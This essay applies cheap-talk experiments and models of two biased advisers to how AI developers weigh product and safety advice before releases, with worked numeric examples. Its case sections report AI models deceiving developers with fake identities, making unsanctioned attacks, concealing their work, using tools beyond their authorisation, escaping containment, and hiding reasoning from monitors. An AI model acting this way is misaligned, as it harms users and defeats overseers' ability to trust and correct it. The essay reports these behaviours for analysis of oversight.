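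This result supports Battaglini's objection to equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs. The rule that makes two opposed experts honest on a single scale also depends on such beliefs. Leaders who wanted to use such a rule would probably have to announce it and find a way to commit to it.

### What the laboratory leaves untested

The subjects were mostly students playing for small sums. Their earnings averaged about $16 for an hour and a half in Hong Kong and about $28 in Taiwan. An executive with a career at stake has more reason to work out what a report means, and an adviser has more reason to slant it. Longer experience within a session made little difference. Battaglini and colleagues ran further sessions with 233 students, some of whom kept the same partners throughout, and the main patterns held. Vespa and Wilson gave some subjects 15 final rounds as decision-makers instead of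 five, also with little effect. Subjects in both studies still had far less experience with each other than colleagues who have worked together for years.

Experimenters also assign the biases, and in most of these studies everyone knows them. A student told to prefer a higher number has no convictions about it, whereas a safety researcher may sincerely believe that the leaders underrate a risk, and the leaders may disagree with her about what her bias is or whether she has one. The wording of the instructions can matter too. Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, described the same game to some subjects in political language and to others in abstract terms. In the early rounds, subjects given the political version exaggerated more in line with their biases.

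Most of these games allow only numbers or a few fixed phrases as messages. Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suggest that this restriction may encourage exaggeration. An adviser who can only send a number can't explain his evidence or admit doubt, and the listener can't ask him questions. Collina and colleagues' experiments with language models don't fill this gap because they didn't test how people respond to conflicting advice.

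In the experiments on committees, two-part decisions and costly lies, both advisers knew the truth exactly, as in Krishna and Morgan's model. These experiments therefore didn't test the benefit of pooling different information or the effect of honest mistakes.

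## How frontier AI developers hear product and safety teams before a release

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who speaks first and whether one adviser hears the other. At an AI developer, this depends on both written rules and habit. Developers publish some of their rules, partly to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, so outsiders can read who advises the leaders about a dangerous model, in what order, and who decides. They seldom learn what the advisers said unless somebody leaks it or the company explains a decision.

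### One recommendation at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

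The leaders get their advice on such models from the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the tests leave it unsure, it can ask for slower and deeper work, such as trials by human experts.
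3. If the model has crossed one, the group also gets a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways in which the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes stronger ones or a different kind of release.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive names, makes the final decision.
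6. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group's members may well disagree, and OpenAI wants them to bring a "diversity of perspectives". But the chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the leaders receive one recommendation with the reasons for it. No rule requires the group to include minority views. The leaders might never learn that members disagreed, as with the reviewers in Catonini and colleagues' model of joint reports.

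The leaders also appoint their advisers, a chair and members who serve for one year and can be reappointed. A member who wants another term has some reason to avoid annoying the leaders, though leaders who wanted honest warnings could reappoint the members who gave them.

OpenAI writes that the group has no power to "filibuster" a release by refusing to advise, and that the leaders can decide without it. This rule makes sense, because a group that could stall forever would in effect have a veto. But it also leaves the leaders free to act on whatever other advice they like. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. Both make it harder for the leaders to ignore the group quietly.

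In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws, and described the April 2025 text as the foundation of its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated a new model by the April 2025 thresholds.

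A larger change may come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It was working on a framework to codify this requirement. Safety staff would then make their case months earlier, when there may be no launch date to defend.

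### Feedback that travels with the report at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, centers on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use and some that only staff use, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

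Anthropic's own subject experts make the assessment and draft the report. Other staff then comment on the draft, mainly to find weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders to comment as well. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for plans to develop or release models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

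The comments distinguish this procedure from OpenAI's. An engineer who thinks the draft understates a danger can reach the chief executive, and later the trustees, even if the drafters disagree. How well this works depends on who comments. Anthropic promises to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" but names no team that has to be asked. The drafters may also settle some objections by changing the text.

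Anthropic also gives the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, a share in the decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The officer approves the report together with the chief executive, and also approves release decisions that rest on the company's risk assessments. The policy's procedures include no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two. In practice the chief executive presumably has more power, since the officer is a member of his staff, but an officer who refused to sign would leave a record that the board could find.

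These steps apply to the Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't write for every release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model. The policy doesn't require the same round of comments on this shorter analysis, so the written rules guarantee less of a hearing for a typical release between two reports than the full procedure suggests. Anthropic also revises the policy often, issuing five versions between February and July 2026.

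### Where the product team comes in

Neither company's document gives a product team a formal role, probably because these policies are about catastrophes, and executives hear about revenue without a policy requiring it. Product managers see the leaders often and work on the budgets and launch plans that the leaders approve, so the leaders surely hear the case for release. Outsiders can't tell whether the leaders hear it before or after the safety advice, or whether either side gets to answer the other.

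| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | staff, in two reports | the company's subject experts |
| Who examines it | the Safety Advisory Group | other staff, usually some outsiders |
| What reaches the leaders | one recommendation with reasons | the report and the comments on it |
| Who decides | the chief executive or a delegate | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
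| Role of the board | can review and reverse | learns of the decision, and must approve some reports |
| Stated role for a product team | none | none |
| Stated right to reply to rival advice | none | comments on the draft only |

Commercial interests also affect the safety advice itself. OpenAI asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A group that follows this instruction has already made some allowance for the launch before it advises the leaders. If the leaders then make another allowance for the product team's wishes, they count the same interest twice.

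Anthropic's Risk Report also weighs risks against benefits in one document. The policy doesn't identify who estimates the benefits. If the subject experts do, one group is presenting both sides. If they take the figures from the business, they are presenting the product team's advice under their own names. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic admits that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes those goals partly so that they don't lose out.

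OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for when a product team argues that a rival will release something just as dangerous anyway. OpenAI may relax its safeguards on this ground only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released such a model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, if this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report, which they normally only receive. Both rules are meant to keep the argument from being overused. Neither company has such a rule for other commercial arguments, such as a promised launch date or a large customer.

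### Evaluators from outside

In autumn 2026, leaders at both companies gained another source of advice: independent evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the research institute GovAI, describes this approach. Previously, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release and without this access. Such tests reveal little about how a company uses its models internally or how good its own tests are.

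In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had such access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for publication to be delayed. The terms also cover conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes.

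Two of the four have described their work in some detail:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They want to know whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could see it in the models' reasoning.
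- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. The team will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating.

Transluce's project is most relevant to the advice that leaders get. A safety team can report a model's test results honestly and still mislead leaders if the tests are poor. A product team that wants to launch has little reason to look for flaws in the tests when the results are good, and a safety team may not see the flaws in tests it designed.

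The right to publish matters because it gives the evaluators an audience besides the leaders. If the leaders ignore a warning, they may have to explain themselves a few months later. Redactions and delays weaken this pressure, since a warning published after the launch can't affect the decision to launch. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". That should at least keep readers from assuming that a gap in a report means the evaluators found no problems.

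Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different promise, made in an accord with the White House. GovAI had recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A six-week visit does not provide continuous assessment, although it could lead to such an arrangement.

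Access also achieves little if developers can ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. Apollo Research's and Transluce's pilots both last weeks or months, and a release outside that period would go ahead without their evaluators.

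Anthropic's policy separately provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, but the timing is a weakness. The reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Under these rules, the comments can embarrass the people who made the decision but will usually come too late to advise them. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

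The policy is stricter about who these reviewers are. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their organisation's survival should not depend on work from Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic only has to commission such a review if a report on models that can largely automate AI research is heavily redacted, or if the trust requests one.

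### GPT-4o: a date before the tests

The best-known early case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

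The safety team in this case was able to run its tests and report the results. But the leaders had already picked a launch date, so the people who wanted the launch had in effect spoken first and won. The testers had a week to find a reason to reverse the decision, which is much harder than answering an open question about whether to release.

The model passed its tests and might have passed longer ones too. The complaint is about how the leaders took advice, because leaders can take advice poorly and still make a decision that turns out well.

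### GPT-6 Astra: a pause and a costly safeguard

Two years later, in August 2026, OpenAI itself paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking ability, but promised to release it eventually. This may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over that risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

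On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described stronger safeguards and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra the same month. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

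An overhead of that size is a real commercial sacrifice, and the launch was a real risk, so neither team can have got everything it wanted. But leaders who had heard only from safety staff might have made the same decision, since the framework allows a release once the safeguards are adequate, so the outcome does not show that the two teams struck a bargain.

Some doubts about the model remained despite the safeguards. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulations. According to Jackson's summary in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

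### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled before launch

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few hours after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the launch had been due in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and its selling point was handling complex tasks with less human supervision. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it might have announced the model, was the next day.

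Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the *Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the newspaper didn't identify the evaluations, but Jain said the model didn't stay within the scope of what users had authorised and didn't report its work to them accurately.

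*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives more detail on both. The model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. These failings are worse together, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model has concealed. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

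Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness". A model that stops to ask whenever its instructions are unclear will leave work unfinished, and customers will complain that it is lazy. The persistence that OpenAI wanted to sell avoids this, but it also sometimes leads a model to do things that nobody asked for, which worried the testers. More training against one fault can bring back the other, and the leaders can't fix this by choosing fewer customers.

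This makes the case a less clear example of product and safety teams with opposing biases. Overstepping may be hard to avoid in a useful agent, so the two teams could well have disagreed about it. But a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, because customers who give it long tasks depend on its reports. A sensible product manager might have wanted to hold it back too. Neither Gangwar nor Kanchwala mentions what OpenAI's product staff advised, or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation.

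Jackson notes the embarrassment of cancelling a model on the eve of the conference and the users who promised to switch to Anthropic. Although OpenAI lost the launch, it kept most of its investment because it retained the underlying base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it. By November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's leaders also had reasons for caution apart from anyone's advice about this model. Since July, according to Kanchwala, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and another had got into an Australian health database. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. Anthropic's leaders had called for slower development, and Altman had backed them. Another incident in October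 would have hurt OpenAI far more than one in the spring, so in the spring it might have launched a model with the same test results.

Jackson thinks it unlikely that OpenAI withheld the model as a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Some people will suspect one anyway, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to private companies making such decisions at all. Even if OpenAI continues to behave sensibly, he argues, its competitors have every incentive to release whatever they have. He calls it "idiotic" to rely on such companies to keep deciding well.

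### Staff who doubt their leaders

Eight weeks later, on 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Mills wrote that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some of those with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Employees at several companies felt that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

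This comes from two technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at cheating for a higher score, including by getting round safety rules. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story. The second worry affects everyone who advises on a release, because if models can fool the tests, both the safety team and the product team have worse information.

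In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which complicates the usual picture of a release decision.

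Recent history supports that last point. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, to models that nobody had released. If so, withholding a model from release is not the safest possible choice. A safety team could even prefer a limited release under close monitoring to heavy internal use without such monitoring. Mills describes some staff who wanted to keep future models inside the companies, others who thought the companies should stop training new ones, and others who believed the problems could be fixed. The "safety team" in a model of two advisers may therefore be several groups that want different things.

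Another Axios story from the same autumn seems at odds with the fear that leaders don't listen. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a few elite researchers with extraordinary influence over their employers. They are so scarce that the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

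Both accounts can be right. Curi's examples of influence mostly concern lobbying, regulation and government deals, where a public letter works well because the position is public. A release decision depends on confidential test results, so a researcher who disagrees with it can't easily argue against it outside the company. A few star researchers with rare skills may also have power over executives that most of Mills's sources lack.

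Researchers who resign or speak out can make their warnings more credible because they have something to lose. Coxon, for example, gave up a job to make his point. But companies can make speaking up riskier than it needs to be. The day before Curi's story appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company described the mishandling as a breach of the trust it needs to keep its systems safe, while Curi read the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Whichever is right, other staff will have noticed the firings. Anthropic's policy limits one deterrent to speaking up by ruling out agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

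### What outsiders don't see

AI developers never publish most of the advice they receive about releases. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, sometimes in redacted form, but that promise doesn't cover a model it decides to cancel. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports but shares the internal comments on them only with its leaders, its board and the trust. Readers can see what the company decided, but not what the product team asked for, what the safety team conceded, or whether either team changed its mind.

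The cases that become public are not representative. Companies announce cancellations they are willing to be known for, and employees go to reporters when they are unhappy. Nobody has much reason to tell a journalist that two teams argued and reached a sensible compromise, and there is nothing to leak when a safety researcher decides that an objection isn't worth the trouble. Counting the known cases therefore wouldn't show how often leaders overrule either side.

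The people who describe these decisions also have their own interests. Jain speaks for OpenAI, both spokespeople were defending their employers, and Mills's sources want the companies to change course. Their accounts deserve the same caution as any other expert's report, with the public now in the position of the decision-maker who lacks the facts.

Even with complete minutes, we couldn't tell how much the product staff or the safety staff affected the decision. Battaglini and colleagues tested what a second adviser added by running the same game with one adviser and with two. But OpenAI decided on GPT-6.1 Astra only once, and nobody can rerun that decision without one of the two groups. Comparing it with the GPT-4o decision doesn't help much, because between the two, the models became far more capable, OpenAI rewrote its framework, new laws arrived, and a summer of break-ins changed what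 the public would forgive.

Developers also don't learn afterwards what the right decision was, unlike the players in an experiment, who find out at the end of each round. They can't observe what a cancelled model would have done in customers' hands, and if a released model causes no disaster, it may have been safe or its users may have been lucky.

Embedded evaluators might fill part of this gap if developers let them read each team's advice before the leaders meet and later compare it with what happened. The pilots that Apollo Research and Transluce have described cover models and tests, but not the teams' advice.

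## A release decision worked through the models

Developers don't publish what their teams advise, so this example uses invented numbers. A company has finished a model and must decide how widely to release it, from 0 (hold) to 1 (full release). A release level of 0.2 would reach only vetted customers, and 0.5 would reach every paying subscriber. The product team has a bias of +0.1 and the safety team −0.2. The example otherwise assumes the uniform-quadratic case, in which both teams know the state and everyone knows the biases.

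The losses in the first table come from putting these numbers into published formulas. The word "inference" marks any later step that goes beyond a published result.

| Whom the leaders hear | What they learn | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | nothing | 0.083 |
| Safety alone | whether the right release is above 0.9 | 0.061 |
| Product alone | whether it is below 0.3 | 0.031 |
| Both, safety last | the exact figure if it is above 0.4 | 0.0053 |
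| Both, product last | the exact figure if it is below 0.8 | 0.0007 |
| Both, with a rebuttal (best equilibrium) | the exact figure | 0 |

The safety team is less useful alone only because its bias is larger. With biases of +0.2 and −0.1, the safety team would be the more useful of the two. A rebuttal can reveal everything the teams know because the sizes of the two biases add up to 0.3, which is below the limit of 0.5. The last three rows also assume that the leaders and both teams agree on what a contradiction would mean, but laboratory subjects did not reach such an agreement.

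### Who should have the last word

If the product team speaks last, the threat of a correction keeps the safety team honest up to 0.8. Above 0.8, the product team can't credibly correct it, so the leaders pick 0.9, which is off by at most 0.1.

If the safety team speaks last, it has to lower the product team's figure by at least 0.4 to be believed, and it can't do that when the figure is below 0.4. The leaders therefore pick 0.2 for every state from 0 to 0.4. A somewhat risky model that should go to many subscribers and a very dangerous one that should never be released would both go to vetted customers.

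The order of speaking matters more when some errors are worse than others. Krishna and Morgan treat an error of a given size as equally bad in every state, but releasing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one. If any error about a model that belongs below 0.4 were ten times as bad, the leaders would still pick 0.2 for the hidden states, so the teams' incentives would not change. But the expected loss would rise to 0.053 if the safety team spoke last and stay at 0.0007 if the product team did (inference). The order of speaking would then change the loss by a factor of 80 instead of 8.

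If releasing too widely were also worse than releasing too narrowly, the leaders would go below 0.2 when they couldn't tell how dangerous a model was. The teams would respond, and the exact figures would change.

In this example the safety team should speak first, though many people would want it to have the last word on a dangerous model. Because the product team might object afterwards, the safety team stays precise about such models (inference). A real company might still want to hear from the safety team last, for instance because new test results could arrive after the product team has spoken. The example leaves this out, since both teams know everything from the start.

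### Leaders who lean towards release

So far the example has assumed that the leaders want what someone with no stake in the launch would choose, but real leaders have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. The models measure each team's bias relative to what the leaders want, so a change in the leaders' wishes changes both biases.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) proves a version of this for a single expert. The expert and the decision-maker both adjust their ideal action to a second fact, such as demand, but by different amounts. After a public forecast of demand, their conversation is the uniform-quadratic game, and the bias is the expected gap between their adjustments.

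For example, suppose each unit of expected demand makes the leaders want 0.1 more release and the product team 0.2 more. A forecast of 1 then gives the product team a bias of 0.1, and a forecast of 2 gives it a bias of 0.2. If the leaders hear only the product team, their loss from imperfect advice would rise from 0.031 to 0.061. A higher demand forecast can therefore make the product team's advice less informative, although the leaders also benefit from what they learn about demand.

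Now suppose the leaders want 0.15 more release than the neutral benchmark. The product team wants 0.05 less than the leaders do, and the safety team wants 0.35 less, so both teams now lean towards caution. By Krishna and Morgan's result on like biases, if the teams speak in turn, the safety team adds nothing to what the product team would say alone. The leaders' lowest achievable loss is about 0.016.

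The table extends this to other leaders (inference). It lets them go slightly past either end of the scale, for example by publishing the model's weights. When the teams have opposing biases, the product team speaks last.

| Leaders' lean from neutral | Product's bias relative to them | Safety's bias relative to them | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0.016 |
| −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.0023 |
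| 0 | +0.10 | −0.20 | 0.0007 |
| +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.25 | 0.0001 |
| +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.35 | 0.016 |

A small lean towards release helps the leaders because it brings them closer to the product team, which checks the other team's advice by objecting to it. At a lean of exactly 0.1, the product team wants the same release as the leaders and tells them everything. Beyond 0.1, both teams want a narrower release than the leaders do, so neither can check the other.

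The average loss understates the problem for the leaders in the last row. The product team is now more cautious than they are, so its reports are least precise about dangerous models. It can only tell them whether the neutral figure is below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87. The leaders release every model in the lowest group at about 0.42, even one that should stay in house.

The leaders' expected loss is 0.038 when measured against the neutral benchmark, of which their lean adds 0.15² = 0.0225. Neutral leaders who heard only the product team would do better, with a loss of 0.031 (inference). A company that wanted better release decisions might therefore gain more from changing what it rewards leaders for than from adding another adviser.

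In theory, the leaders could still learn everything by having the teams report at the same time and believing the higher figure. But honest mistakes would undermine this method, and a company that settled every disagreement in favour of the wider release would look odd.

Sharing the decision, as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do, could also help. Suppose the chief executive leans 0.15 towards release, the officer is neutral, and they settle halfway, which is only an assumption. Their joint lean is 0.075, which is less than the product team's and more than the safety team's, so the teams again have opposing biases relative to them. The loss against the neutral benchmark falls to about 0.006, and nearly all of it comes from the remaining lean (inference).

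### Two extreme teams

If the product team's bias were 0.5 and the safety team's were −0.5, Krishna and Morgan's crossfire effect would apply. The leaders would learn nothing, and their loss would be 0.083. The same could happen at a company that stages a debate between its keenest advocate of launching and its firmest opponent. If only the safety team were that extreme, the loss would be at most 0.0007 if the product team spoke last and 0.031 if the safety team did.

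Whether a team is extreme also depends on how much is still undecided (inference). Suppose early tests have shown that the right release is between 0.3 and 0.6. A team now counts as an extremist if its bias is at least half the width of that range, or 0.15. The safety team's bias of 0.2 was moderate on the full scale but is extreme here, although its views haven't changed.

Without advice, the leaders would now lose 0.0075. They would lose just as much if the safety team spoke last, because nobody could credibly tell them anything. If the product team spoke last, the leaders would learn the exact state whenever it was between 0.3 and 0.4, and their loss would fall to 0.0022. Even with a rebuttal, the leaders could no longer learn the whole truth. A final meeting before a launch, when most of the uncertainty has gone, may look like this. The leaders would get more from the same two teams by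 consulting them earlier.

### A choice between launching and holding

Suppose the company can only launch or hold, and launching is right when the state is above 0.5. The product team wants to launch when the state is above 0.4, and the safety team when it is above 0.7. The loss from a wrong decision is now the distance between the state and 0.5, so these losses cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

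Under Sanesi and Vaccari's cheap-talk benchmark, when the teams disagree, the leaders know only that the state is between 0.4 and 0.7. The average is 0.55, so they launch. Launching is a mistake when the state is between 0.4 and 0.5, and their average loss is 0.005, exactly what it would be if they asked only the product team. On the sliding scale, by contrast, adding the safety team cut the loss from 0.031 to 0.0007.

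The result applies to launch meetings that end in a "go" or "no go" vote. The company could restore intermediate options, such as a release to vetted customers. Two extra options would not recreate the sliding scale, but they would give the leaders a decision that one of the teams considers too extreme, which makes a correction believable (inference).

If advisers lose something by lying, a different procedure works, in which two advisers with opposing biases speak publicly, one after the other. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) compares private and public advice from advisers with like or opposing biases. Of the arrangements it studies, only this one has an equilibrium that leads to the right yes-or-no decision without anybody lying and that survives if the advisers can discuss their plans beforehand.

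In the example, the product team speaks first. If it recommends holding the release, the leaders hold it. If it recommends launching, they launch unless the safety team makes a claim so extreme that the team would never benefit from making it about a model that should be launched.

How extreme a report must be to persuade the leaders depends on the penalty for lying. Suppose a team that gets its way gains the distance between the state and its threshold, and a team that lies loses the square of the size of its lie. When the state is at the leaders' threshold of 0.5, the safety team gains 0.2 from a hold, so it would lie by at most √0.2, or about 0.45. The leaders therefore hold only if the safety team reports about 0.05 or lower.

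If the true figure is 0.45 and the product team falsely claims 0.5, the safety team will report 0.05, because it gains 0.25 from a hold and loses only 0.16 by lying. The product team gains nothing from its own lie, so it tells the truth. If the true figure is 0.55, the safety team would lose 0.25 by reporting 0.05 and gain only 0.15 from a hold, so it doesn't object. In equilibrium both teams are honest and the leaders always decide correctly.

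A launch review could copy this by having the product team make its case in front of the safety team and setting a high bar for a veto (inference). That might alarm people who think whoever wants to launch should bear the burden of proof. Vaccari found that the order of the two advisers doesn't matter, so the safety team could go first and the product team could face the high bar instead.

### Test results the leaders can check

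If the teams can hide evidence but not fake it, Milgrom and Roberts's result gives the right release on the sliding scale, and Sanesi and Vaccari's gives the right yes-or-no decision. Sanesi and Vaccari's result holds in every equilibrium, not just the best one.

This applies to companies where both teams can open the test logs and show them to the leaders. If only the safety team had the logs, nobody could prove that a model between 0.5 and 0.7 should be launched, and the leaders might wrongly hold it back (inference). Giving product staff access to safety results might prevent such delays.

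But experts can prove less with a log than they can in the models. They can prove that an AI model helped with 3 of 50 dangerous requests, but not that the right release is 0.4. Someone still has to judge what the score means for customers, and others can't check that judgement the way they can check the log. A real release decision probably combines checkable evidence about the AI model with cheap talk about what to do (inference).

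### Teams that know different facts

The product team may have run a trial with users while the safety team tested for misuse. In Battaggion and Karakoç's model of advisers with noisy signals, the product team's bias is below the limit of 0.125 for honest reporting and the safety team's is above it. The safety team would recommend caution whatever it found, so the leaders would ignore it. They would then lose 0.056, compared with 0.042 if both teams reported honestly.

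*Learning from Experts*, a 2008 survey, reports that Austen-Smith found little difference between advisers with similar biases and advisers with opposing ones, although advisers disclosed more when they spoke in turn than when they reported at the same time. The safety team's problem is the size of its bias rather than its direction.

Leaders could still get honest answers from the safety team by asking questions whose answers would change the decision more. In this model, an adviser tells the truth when his report moves the decision by at least twice his bias, which is 0.4 for the safety team. The team might shade an answer that would move the release from 0.5 to 0.4, but not one that would move it from 0.5 to 0, because it doesn't want to fully hold back a release that deserves 0.5 (inference).

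Capability thresholds like OpenAI's may discourage a moderately cautious team from giving false warnings, because a finding that a model has reached the "High" level has large consequences. The team has less reason to be truthful about a series of small decisions, such as adding one more country or raising a usage limit, because a false warning about any of them would do the team little harm.

### A safety team that depends on the product side

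Suppose product managers influence the safety team's budgets and promotions, so the team gives some weight to what they want. The safety team's bias ranges from −0.2, when it gives their wishes no weight, to +0.1, when it gives them all the weight. The losses below follow from the single-expert formula, but treating career pressure as a shift in bias is an inference.

| Weight on the product team's wishes | Safety team's bias | Loss with the safety team alone |
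|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 0.061 |
| One half | −0.05 | 0.016 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Nine tenths | +0.07 | 0.022 |
| All | +0.10 | 0.031 |

In this example, some dependence improves the overcautious team's advice by bringing its position closer to the leaders'. Once dependence exceeds two thirds, both teams lean towards release, and if they speak in turn, the leaders should listen only to the less biased team.

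The table assumes that the leaders know how dependent the safety team is. Suppose they still think its bias is −0.2 when it has fully adopted the product team's view. The safety team speaks first and overstates the right figure by 0.1, and the product team agrees. The leaders take this agreement as strong evidence and release nearly every model 0.1 too widely. Their loss is about 0.009, 14 times what they expect (inference). If they later discover the pattern and treat the teams as one biased adviser, their loss rises to 0.031, because the teams can no longer credibly give exact figures.

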